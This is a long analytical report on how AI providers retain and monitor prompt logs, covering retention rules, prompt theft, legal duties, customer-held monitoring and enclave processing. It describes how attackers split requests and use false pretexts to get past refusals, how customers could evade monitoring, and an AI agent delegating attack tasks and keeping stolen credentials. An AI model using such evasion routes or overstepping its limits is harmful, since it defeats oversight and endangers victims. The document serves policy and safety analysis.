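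By default, no Anthropic employee can read the logs. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system has flagged it, and every access goes into a record that they cannot alter. Anthropic automatically deletes the logs after 30 days, except for flagged material and anything the law requires it to keep. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive records of who looked at their data. Forrester adds that Anthropic promised not to train models on the logs or use them for anything except safety. Customers still have to trust Anthropic on most of this, although the access records give them something to check.

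Customers objected to the change in their contracts as much as to the risk. Forrester told its clients that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements they had negotiated, and that they could not opt out. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) warned people in regulated professions to consider the rule before giving Fable 5 another sensitive document. Forrester also noticed that the 30 days matched a period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and suggested that safety monitoring and government access were now closely related. That argument seems weak, because the order covers models before their release and the rule covers customers' prompts afterwards. Courts' treatment of stored chats better supports the worry about government access.

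In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could seriously hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. OpenAI did not follow, and in August it announced Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across conversations without giving OpenAI's staff the text. The Stack's *new anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* reports that an Anthropic employee said the next day that the company had been working with more than 100 customers on monitoring data in storage they control, a system Anthropic calls Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

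Less than three months after the rule began, Anthropic softened it by offering eligible customers temporary ZDR for Fable, for their own internal business applications, until they move to the new system. Live classifiers and enforcement still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the option if it finds misuse. The 30-day rule remains the default, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* still lists all six models as unavailable under ZDR without express authorisation. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the change in its headline.

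This concession is in some tension with the claim that retention is essential, but the calculation suggests a reason for it. If only one in a million of these vetted accounts is malicious, 40 suspicious requests raise the probability that an account is malicious to just 0.3%, so the logs are less useful. Account theft weakens this reasoning. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco researchers found signs that some hackers were using compromised business accounts, and a vetted customer's account would be an especially attractive target.

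### What the threat reports show

The best public evidence for keeping logs is AI companies' published reports of misuse they have stopped. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers broke their work into small tasks that looked harmless separately and told Claude that they were testing a company's defences. After detecting them, Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts and notified victims. A live classifier might have led to the bans, but Anthropic would have struggled to identify the victims without stored conversations.

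OpenAI and Google have described similar behaviour. In an October 2025 report, OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused direct requests from Russian-speaking malware developers. They then asked for separate pieces of code, each harmless by itself, and probably assembled the malware elsewhere. Google reported in November 2025 that its Gemini model had refused to help a hacker linked to China, who then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, got help, and later used the same excuse again. Someone who reads the refusal and the new excuse together will suspect that the excuse is false, a conclusion the second request alone doesn't support.

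These cases show that logs are useful to investigators, but not how much misuse live classifiers would have missed. Companies can report only the campaigns they caught, and they rarely explain which signal first led them to an attacker. Cisco's researchers learned how hackers use AI from prompt histories that the hackers had accidentally left exposed on the internet. The hackers had mostly used closed models to write malware and search for software flaws, so a fair amount of misuse evidently gets past the safeguards of companies that do keep logs.

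No provider appears to have published a controlled comparison. One would be fairly easy to run on traffic that a company already stores. The company could run its live classifiers and its full pipeline on the same month of requests, then have reviewers judge whether each alarm was right without knowing which system raised it. Repeating the test with one, seven and 30 days of history would show whether a shorter period catches almost as much. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether 30 days is the right amount, even if they accept that some history is necessary.

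### Stolen prompts

People put passwords, medical details and company secrets into prompts, so a log of prompts is worth stealing. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that his team at the security company Dragos put canary tokens into about two million prompts to measure how well providers protect these logs. A canary token is bait, such as a web link or password, that exists nowhere else, so anyone who uses it must have got it from that prompt. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, adds that the prompts went to widely used AI services from July to November 2026 and that the bait included working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts.

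Attackers had broken into three companies that host AI models, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) notes that some of those requests never reached a model because the company rejected them first. The attackers must have been copying traffic as it arrived, so deleting it afterwards would not have helped. In the other two breaches, the stolen requests included some marked zero data retention (ZDR), a privacy flag that Moore said doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

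Companies have themselves since described two incidents that show the difference between stored and live data. Cornelißen (2026) summarises both in *Dragos*, though Dragos has not named the companies it found had been breached.

At Together AI, an AI coding agent accidentally published an access token for a private data store. Someone used the token to download stored samples of customers' prompts and searched them for passwords. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) confirms that prompts from June and July leaked. Prompts the company had not stored could not have leaked this way, and Together AI has since made ZDR the default for new accounts. At Phala, an attacker took over a server that lacked some of its usual protections and could read requests during processing for about 18 days, which ZDR does not protect against.

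Dragos also found companies that did not seem to respect customers' privacy settings. The systems of one unnamed Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". In another case, somebody posted a secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have been reading a stored copy.

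*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises a notice from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, which explained that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, including ones marked ZDR, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. The company said it had recorded only links and internet addresses. It deleted the links and switched off the mechanism on the routes where it had confirmed the problem. Checking links for malware is an ordinary security measure, but a private link can itself give access to a document, so the monitoring broke the promise of privacy in this case.

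Many of these requests travelled through intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to various hosting companies. Those companies may pass the requests on again, and every company along the way can read the whole prompt. OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. Some of these removals were precautions. OpenRouter is also adapting Dragos's method to run such tests regularly. Canaries can prove that someone read a prompt, but a copy may still be stored even if no one triggers the canary.

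Dragos's results support both sides to some extent. They show that hosting companies lose prompts and that logs add to what a thief can take. But much of the theft affected live traffic, and the three breaches are weak evidence of how well Anthropic or OpenAI would guard a 30-day log.

### Chats that a court ordered OpenAI to keep

A court can also override a promise to delete logs after 30 days. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had written for its users. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days, and "temporary" chats that users had expected to disappear.

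OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices. Its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the ones it had already preserved. In November the judge ordered it to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. Probably few of the people who wrote those conversations had any connection to the dispute.

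The order did not affect business customers who used OpenAI's models under zero data retention (ZDR), because there were no logs to preserve. This is the best argument for deletion over access controls. A company can stop its employees from reading logs and can encrypt them against thieves, but if it holds the keys, it can't refuse a valid court order.

### What the law requires

European law limits logging in some cases and requires it in others. Under the GDPR, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, must not keep it longer than necessary, and often has to erase it on request. The GDPR doesn't forbid safety logs. It recognises network security as a legitimate interest, and the right to erasure has exceptions. But the company has to justify how long it keeps the logs, which is difficult without evidence that keeping them for 30 days catches more misuse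 than keeping them for seven.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to log events automatically. Providers of these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

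The two laws conflict less than they seem to. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply where other EU law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act also requires a record of events that helps people identify risks and monitor the system, but this record need not include the full text of every prompt. A bank could record when its system scored an applicant, which version it used and who approved the result. This log would help an auditor reconstruct a bad decision, but it would be little help in detecting a hacker who splits an attack into questions that each look harmless. These rules apply to high-risk systems, which general chatbots normally aren't, so they don't normally require chatbot providers to keep conversations for misuse monitoring.

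De Mello Barreto finds that US law leaves providers considerable freedom. They may monitor users who have consented and may tell the police about an immediate danger of death or serious injury, but they have no clear duty to do so. The law on child sexual abuse material could serve as a model. It requires companies to report what they find but doesn't require them to look for it, and US courts have accepted this partly because the companies search by choice. But a company can avoid having anything to report by not looking, or by adopting encryption that makes looking impossible.

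His other model is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes banks keep records of customers and transactions. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, in part because the government still needed legal process to see the records. Chatbot conversations reveal far more than bank transfers, so de Mello Barreto thinks courts might reject blanket record-keeping of them. He suggests scanning only for signs of catastrophic misuse, deleting the rest after a fixed period and barring the police from using the data for other crimes. The bar on police use would be hard to maintain if a scan for biological weapons turned up evidence of a planned murder.

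### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

A company that keeps and reads conversations must still decide when to act on them. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. *The Wall Street Journal* reported later that month that OpenAI had known about the attacker's ChatGPT account for eight months.

OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. Employees read them, and about a dozen discussed what to do. Some wanted to tell the Canadian police. The company banned the account but did not report it, because its threshold for going to the police was a credible and imminent plan to harm others, and it saw none. It contacted the police only after the shooting.

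Every stage of OpenAI's monitoring had worked, at least for that account. The company had the text, its software found the right conversations, and the people who read them disagreed about what they meant. Keeping more data would not have settled that disagreement. Reporting every flagged user is not an easy answer either. If one in 1,000 people flagged for violent conversations would go on to attack someone, reporting them all would send the police to 999 others for every attacker, including some teenagers writing fiction and people in distress who might stop confiding in anyone.

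That supports a high threshold, but it doesn't show that OpenAI set its threshold correctly. A company worried enough to ban someone could ask a threat assessment specialist for a second opinion, or report to a body that can check whether the person has access to weapons or is already known to the police. After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and would have reported the account under the new ones.

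OpenAI also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. It discovered this account only when the police published the attacker's name.

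## Automated monitoring of data that the customer holds

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI employees read the flagged conversations and decided what to do. For business customers that want zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI and Anthropic have since built systems that leave most of this work to the customer. The customer stores the conversations, the provider's software searches them for misuse, and the customer's staff investigate whatever it flags. OpenAI calls its system Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic calls its own Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

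### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its system on 19 August 2026. Its older checks for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction separately, while the new system works across related interactions:

1. The customer sets up storage that it controls, which holds its prompts and the model's responses.
2. OpenAI's software examines related interactions together. It looks for people who keep probing the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as research. It also looks for AI agents that carry on after a user has told them to stop.
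3. When the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity.
4. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account.
5. The customer investigates with the records in its own systems. If it wants to appeal or explain itself, it can choose to send OpenAI the relevant content.

OpenAI also described a version in which it stores the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. The software must still be able to decrypt the text to read it. OpenAI's technical FAQ for an existing encryption product describes one way to allow this. OpenAI generates a key for the data, that key is encrypted with the customer's key, and the customer gives OpenAI permission to encrypt and decrypt with the customer's key. The customer can lock the data by withdrawing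 that permission, but until then OpenAI's systems can decrypt it. Private Safety Processing may handle keys differently.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is for eligible businesses and developers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that nothing changes for people with ordinary ChatGPT accounts, who never had zero data retention.

### When OpenAI can keep the content after all

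In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models in two cases. In both, it must notify the customer in writing beforehand.

Under "Private Retention", formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and its staff review the logs only if the law requires it. The notice is the only condition the documentation sets for imposing this arrangement, and it refers customers to an appendix of a technical white paper for details. The legal exception implies that someone can decrypt the logs when the law requires it. This protection is weaker than the one described in August, under which OpenAI's staff could not read the content at all.

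"Safety Retention" goes further by allowing OpenAI to keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff to read that content. OpenAI may impose Safety Retention only if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. The customer's other content remains under the old terms.

OpenAI says that for one of its newer interfaces, Private Retention may cover flagged content and a sample of requests, but it gives no sampling rate. Sampling could miss the attacks that cross-request monitoring is meant to catch. If someone split an attack into two harmless-looking questions and OpenAI kept a random tenth of unflagged requests, it would have a 1% chance of keeping both questions. Keeping all requests from a random tenth of accounts would raise that chance to 10%, provided both questions came from the same account.

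ZDR also doesn't cover some features. Uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs, for example, leave data on OpenAI's servers even when a customer has switched ZDR on.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

A system that Anthropic announced on 1 September 2026 lets customers keep their activity data in their own accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic, so old conversations drop out as new ones arrive. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. The announcement doesn't give the length of the window. The Stack reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies. Unless Anthropic sets a minimum, a customer that deletes data quickly might leave the software too little history to detect a slow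 attack.

When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it writes a "Safety Case" for the customer. Pogorelec explains that security teams can fetch it from their cloud storage or have it sent to the software they already use to collect security alerts. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, welcomes this arrangement, in which the bank keeps custody of the data and Anthropic runs the detection.

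Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. If a customer chooses only its own storage, Anthropic's staff may still read flagged logs. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer's cloud provider charges for storing and moving the data.

Customers also lose some functions. According to Anthropic's documentation, its batch-processing system does not accept new jobs under this arrangement, and using a customer-managed key turns off a feature that makes the most capable models answer in a fixed format. Uploaded files and code that runs on Anthropic's servers are not covered by the protection. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its software to block features that aren't covered, so a developer could use one and leave data with Anthropic without noticing.

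### Rollout and the temporary exemption

OpenAI planned to start rolling out the system in September. By late November, its documentation listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option and referred customers to a set-up guide. Neither the documentation nor the announcement gives the number of customers using the system.

Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported on 24 November that Anthropic had deployed its system to its first customers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, described it on the same day as a public beta. The system works on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and support for Microsoft's is still to come. Although the beta is described as public, customers have to pass an eligibility check, and Anthropic's *Enterprise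 Frontier Safeguards* warns that applying does not guarantee access.

Anthropic offers eligible customers temporary ZDR for Claude Fable, but on Amazon Bedrock it ends on 31 December 2026. After that, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page, AWS will keep all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. The same page still describes customer-held storage on Bedrock as a plan, although Pogorelec lists Bedrock among the platforms in the beta. A bank that relies on the temporary ZDR therefore has a few weeks to find out which terms will apply to it in January.

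| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Location of content | The customer's infrastructure; OpenAI's servers under Private Retention | The customer's own cloud account, if it chooses this |
| Keys | The customer's, according to the August announcement | The customer's, if it chooses this |
| Signal to the provider | Category and severity | The announcement mentions only flags to the customer |
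| Human review | The customer's staff; OpenAI's see only what the customer shares | The customer's staff, if it chooses fully automated review |
| Exceptions | Private Retention, Safety Retention, unsupported features, suspected child abuse images | Unsupported features; Anthropic's general ZDR terms also allow storage to comply with the law or combat misuse |

On the help page that gives the general terms, Anthropic adds that it keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with ZDR. Anthropic may therefore know that a classifier flagged a request without having the request itself. The page doesn't make clear whether Anthropic also keeps the results of the new cross-request monitoring.

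### Attacks spread over several customers

Both companies justify their systems partly by the need to connect activity across accounts. Connecting activity is easy when the accounts belong to one customer, because all the records are in one place. Neither company explains in its announcement whether the software may combine content from different customers.

The attacker described earlier spreads 40 slightly suspicious requests over eight accounts, so that each account looks almost harmless. If one bank owns all eight accounts and the software can link them, the combined evidence may justify a closer look. But if the accounts belong to eight different companies, the evidence is split among eight separate stores. OpenAI receives a signal only after its software has found a risk, so in this case it would probably receive no signals and have nothing to compare.

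Cloud platforms divide the evidence further. When customers use Claude through Bedrock or a Google-managed version, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and keeps the data in its own environment. AWS says it does not share retained content with the companies that make the models. If an attacker used one stolen account on Bedrock and another on Anthropic's own platform, AWS and Anthropic would each have only part of the evidence.

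Providers could reduce this problem without collecting everyone's text. Antivirus companies send all their customers the same list of known threats, and Anthropic could similarly send every customer's monitor a description of a newly discovered attack. But at least one customer must first discover the attack by investigating a flag, and then share what it finds.

Most attackers have little reason to go to this trouble, because they can open cheap consumer accounts instead, and the provider keeps logs of those. Attackers with stolen logins from several large companies are rarer, but more likely to be the well-funded groups that providers worry about most. Pogorelec mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. That report doesn't show whether the attackers used several customers'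 accounts, but an operation that can reuse credentials could in principle do so.

### A customer that ignores the flag

The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim. If a thief is using a bank's AI account, or the bank's AI agent is breaking into an internal database, the bank wants to know and can act faster than Anthropic could. Its security team knows which employees are on holiday and which have permission to attack the bank's own network.

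If the customer's management is behind the misuse, the wrongdoers receive the flag, learn what the software detected, and can change their methods. OpenAI has some protection against this because it also receives the category and severity and can restrict the account without the customer's cooperation. It can also impose Safety Retention and have its own staff read whatever the classifiers flag from then on. But OpenAI has to give notice first, so a guilty customer has time to stop or move to another provider, and OpenAI can't recover conversations it never kept.

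Anthropic's announcement leaves the next step to the customer's staff and doesn't describe what happens if they do nothing. Anthropic's rules and live classifiers apply to customers under the temporary exemption, so the company keeps some power to act there. AWS is the clearest of the three companies about what happens if a customer does nothing. It may ask a customer about suspected misuse and suspend the customer if nobody replies. A dishonest customer could still send a plausible explanation that AWS can't easily check, at least where AWS has kept no content.

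A customer that controls the storage might also delete or alter a record before the software reads it. Anthropic's name for the stored material, "Sealed Safety Data", suggests some protection against tampering, but not what kind. The provider could sign and number every record so that its software would detect a change or a gap. The provider would then have to stop serving customers whose records had gaps or who had withdrawn the decryption key. Otherwise, a malicious customer could switch off the monitoring and keep using the model.

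Both companies restrict these arrangements to approved customers, so neither relies on monitoring alone. A large bank would find a written warning difficult to ignore, because a regulator or court might later ask what the bank did about it. A small company with little reputation to lose has less reason to act on one.

### False alarms that the provider can't read

Anthropic acknowledges that human review of flags helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. It moved this review to the customer because many customers' rules restrict who may see the content. As a result, Anthropic loses the easiest way to find out how often its software is wrong.

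Suppose the software monitors 100,000 accounts, ten of which are malicious. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent account in 1,000. This produces about 109 flags, of which only nine are correct. A provider that receives only a category and a severity for each flag can't tell which ones are correct. If it restricts accounts based on the flags alone, most of the customers it restricts will be innocent.

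OpenAI's appeals process helps with individual mistakes, but it gives a skewed picture of the software's errors. Customers have a reason to appeal when OpenAI restricts their accounts, but much less reason to report a false alarm that had no consequences. Those with the most sensitive work are also the least able to send evidence. For example, a drug company's questions about viruses are the kind that might trigger a biology classifier, and they may also be the company's most valuable secrets.

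According to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't use the monitored content to train its classifiers either. That protects customers, but it also keeps Anthropic from using the classifiers' mistakes on that content to improve them. Anthropic can still study the classifiers' errors on traffic it keeps under the 30-day rule, but the results may not apply to the legal, medical and financial work whose data customers now hold themselves.

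Customers could send the provider a single verdict on each flag, such as "misuse", "authorised" or "unclear", without sharing any text. If they answered honestly, the provider would know how many of its flags were right and in which categories. It would still learn nothing about the attacks that the software missed. To estimate those, the customer's own reviewers would have to read a random sample of the conversations that the software had not flagged.

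In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of such systems. He leads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, so OpenAI, at least, evidently doesn't consider these problems solved.

### What the customer can verify

A customer can open a Safety Case and confirm that it contains no prompts or responses. The customer can also use its own storage and audit logs to record when the monitoring software reads its files, and it can withdraw the key. These are real controls that require little trust in Anthropic.

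The customer's logs would show that the provider's software had read a file, but not what happened to the text afterwards, including whether the software had kept a copy. Pogorelec reports that only automated systems on the provider's side can reach the conversations, so the provider's software does read them. Anthropic also warns that customers may have to pay "data egress fees", which cloud companies charge when data leaves their network. This suggests that in some set-ups the text leaves the customer's cloud for analysis, and that the promise is more about where the data is stored than where the software processes it.

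The provider has to receive the prompt to answer it. Unless the model itself runs in sealed hardware, the customer is trusting the provider not to keep the text afterwards, as it did under the older form of ZDR. Storing a copy in the customer's cloud doesn't change that, but for a customer that previously had ZDR, it creates a new log that a thief could steal or a court could demand.

Each alert can carry very little information. If OpenAI used 20 categories and four levels of severity, an alert would have 80 possible values, or about 6.3 bits. At roughly one bit per letter of English, someone would need nearly 500 alerts to smuggle out a page of 3,000 letters. An alert can still be revealing in context, since a high-severity biology flag from a small vaccine company gives away something about its research. The limit also holds only if nothing else is sent out, and the customer can't see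 whether anything is.

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible and thinks the difficulty is in verifying it. He also points out that a system can't recognise behaviour over time without storing some information. When an arrangement is described as zero retention, customers therefore need to know what the monitor stores between scans, such as a running score for each employee, and who holds it.

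### The missing detection rates

Neither company's announcement includes a detection rate or a false alarm rate, so the claim that these systems combine the privacy of ZDR with the safety of retained logs is supported only by the companies' word. The systems plausibly catch more than live classifiers do, because they have more context. It is unknown how much they miss that the provider's own investigators would find by reading retained logs.

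A convincing test would use staged attacks, because nobody knows how many real ones go unnoticed. With customers' permission, a test team could plant 100 campaigns among ordinary traffic. Of these, 25 would each run within a single conversation, 25 across several conversations in one account, 25 across several accounts of one customer, and 25 across several customers. The provider would run its live classifiers, its new automated system, and its ordinary process with human review on the same traffic. It would then publish how many campaigns each method caught, how quickly, and how many innocent accounts each flagged.

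Even this would give fairly rough figures. If a system caught 20 of the 25 campaigns in one group, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 93%. But if it caught 20 campaigns within one account and two across customers, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

Large customers don't need to wait for the providers to do this. A bank that already pays specialists to attack its own network could get Anthropic's agreement for those specialists to spread a staged attack over several Claude accounts, and then see whether a Safety Case arrives. The bank could publish the result without revealing any prompts.

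## Encrypted and confidential processing of prompts

When a bank keeps its Claude logs in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software still reads them. Other companies have built AI services designed so that the operator can never read a conversation. On 13 May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a service of this kind for the general public on WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, the company doesn't save these conversations and processes them in a secure environment that it can't see into. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* treats the launch as the moment this design became a mass-market product.

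### Three ways to hide a prompt from the operator

With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation hold the keys, and the messaging company passes on text it can't read. A chatbot complicates this because the model has to read the text, and the best models are too large to run on a phone. In the ordinary version of Meta AI on WhatsApp, Meta becomes one of the recipients. The assistant receives only messages that mention it or that somebody shares with it. Maldita.es' *Es falso que la IA de Meta pueda acceder a "todos" tus* (2026) explains this in correcting a popular rumour that it can access everything.

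Homomorphic encryption would let a server run the model without decrypting the prompt. Secret masks like those in secure aggregation would be enough if the server only had to add, since the phone could subtract them from the total. But language models also need multiplication, and they use more complicated functions that the server has to approximate with long chains of encrypted additions and multiplications. Each step adds a little noise to the encrypted values, and the server must repeatedly reduce it with a refresh that takes a lot of computation.

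Running a model on encrypted data is still far too slow for a chatbot. In *THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), an encrypted run of BERT-base, a 2018 model with 110 million weights, took about ten minutes for 128 tokens on one graphics processor. An ordinary run takes a few milliseconds. Secure multi-party computation is also too slow. With three servers, *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) needed about five minutes per token for a model with seven billion weights, so an answer of 200 tokens would take nearly 17 hours. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that modern AI needs millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these techniques can handle, such as producing a digital signature.

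Companies therefore use trusted execution environments (TEEs), which decrypt the prompt inside sealed hardware and run the model at almost normal speed. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports that the protection added less than 1% to the response time of a 32-billion-parameter model on inputs of about 8,000 tokens.

Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, called this technology "the equivalent" of end-to-end encryption in a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. In *AI Assistants*, de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues reject that comparison. End-to-end encryption depends on mathematics and correct software, while a TEE also depends on the chip's design and everyone who helped make it. They consider TEEs much better than ordinary processing but no substitute for end-to-end encryption, and would keep processing on the phone wherever possible. In *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*,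 Knodel and Fábrega (2025) add that messaging apps should leave AI features off until a user turns them on.

### One prompt through WhatsApp

Incognito Chat runs on a system that Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025) describes in detail. A prompt takes this route:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential from Meta, which shows that it runs the real WhatsApp without showing whose phone it is. It can use the credential only a limited number of times.
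2. It encrypts a connection request and sends it through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request. It removes the address and passes the request to Meta.
3. Meta's gateway checks the credential and picks a server without knowing who is asking.
4. The server sends a signed attestation of the software it is running. The phone checks the signature and confirms that Cloudflare, a third company, has recorded the software's fingerprint in a log. If a check fails, the phone sends no messages.
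5. The phone and the enclave agree on a key that Meta doesn't have. The phone then sends the prompt together with the earlier conversation, because the enclave remembers nothing between requests.
6. A program in the enclave passes the text to one or more models, which may run on other attested servers, and returns the answer.

This separation has gaps. Once the gateway has picked a server, some features connect the phone directly to that server, which may reveal the phone's IP address to Meta. If the model needs current information, it writes a search query, which leaves the enclave as readable text and passes through Meta to a search company. Meta limits each prompt to five queries of up to 100 characters and doesn't attach the user's identity, but a query that combines a rare illness with a small town might still identify somebody. Users can see the queries and can switch web search off.

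Google's system, Private AI Compute, requires users to trust Google much more. Google's *Private AI Compute* mentions suggestions and summaries of recordings on Pixel phones as early uses. Anderson and colleagues, whom Google hired to review the system, explain that the phone doesn't check the server's attestation itself. It encrypts data with a key that Google's key store will use only for servers that another Google system has approved. The reviewers conclude that this protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as a whole could still decide to extract users' data. They also found that the timing of messages through the relay might identify users. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), Google considers this risk low because so many people use the system at once.

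In 2024, Apple launched Private Cloud Compute, which runs on chips Apple designed. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) warned that so much proprietary technology would make outside audits considerably harder. Unmitigated Risk (2026) reports that Apple now publishes every production build to a transparency log, which partly addresses this concern. Confer is a smaller service from Moxie Marlinspike, who helped bring end-to-end encryption to WhatsApp a decade ago. In *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*, Muffett quotes Marlinspike's plan to build Confer's technology into Meta AI, and predicts a "safety regulatory meltdown".

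### What the operator loses

Encryption and anonymity hinder different parts of safety work, since encryption keeps the operator from reading a conversation and anonymity hides who the user is.

| Task | What prevents it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a flagged conversation | Encryption | Automatic refusal; anything the user chooses to share |
| Linking requests to an account | Anonymity | A limit on requests per account |
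| Banning an abusive user | Anonymity, and hidden classifier results | Ending the conversation |
| Debugging a failure | Encryption, and the removal of remote logins | Counters, approved log messages, redacted error reports |
| Reconstructing an incident | Encryption, and deletion | Records on the user's phone |

If the enclave sent Meta a category and severity, as OpenAI's system does, together with an account number, Meta could ban the user without reading the conversation. Without the account number, Meta would learn only how common such misuse was. Meta's design doesn't reveal even that. It disguises the traffic between the enclave's programs so that nobody outside can infer a classifier's result from, for example, the size of a message.

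Anonymity helps protect encrypted prompts, so Meta would weaken that protection if it kept the encryption but dropped the anonymity. If staff knew whose request they were routing, a corrupt employee could send one person's prompts to a compromised server. When the route is random and anonymous, an attacker who wants a particular person's messages has to compromise much of the system.

Engineers also have much less information for diagnosing failures. They can't log in to the running machines, and only messages that match an approved list leave the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) adds that TEEs disable the ordinary tools for pausing and tracing a program. If an engineer hears that the model gave dangerous medical advice, the user has to supply the prompt before the engineer can test it on a separate copy of the model.

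WhatsApp does let users keep such evidence by exporting a report containing their requests, the answers and the fingerprints of the software that produced them. With Meta's help, an investigator could use the fingerprints to find the right version of the software and run the prompt again. But the reports are off by default and leave out messages that are no longer available, which is a serious weakness when conversations disappear by design. If a chat contributed to somebody's death, their family might find no trace of it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at Surrey University, told the BBC that he thinks people's questions to an AI should stay private, but warned of a lack of accountability for the answers.

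Meta's staff also could not discuss a user the way OpenAI's staff discussed the Tumbler Ridge attacker. The safeguards Cathcart describes in *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* (Chan, 2026) involve no human reviewers. The chatbot steers the user towards helpful information, then refuses to answer, and eventually stops responding. Meta also limited the first version to text and requires users to confirm their age.

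### Safety checks inside the enclave

A classifier can run in the enclave alongside the model, since both can read the text there. Google's servers use this method to check each answer against Google's policies before returning it. Meta's list of logged software includes thresholds and a database for "integrity" checks, Meta's usual term for fighting abuse. Like other live classifiers, these checks can follow a whole conversation but can't link separate conversations.

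A cheaper check reads the model's own activations. An activation probe is a small formula trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. If h is the list of activations at some layer, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

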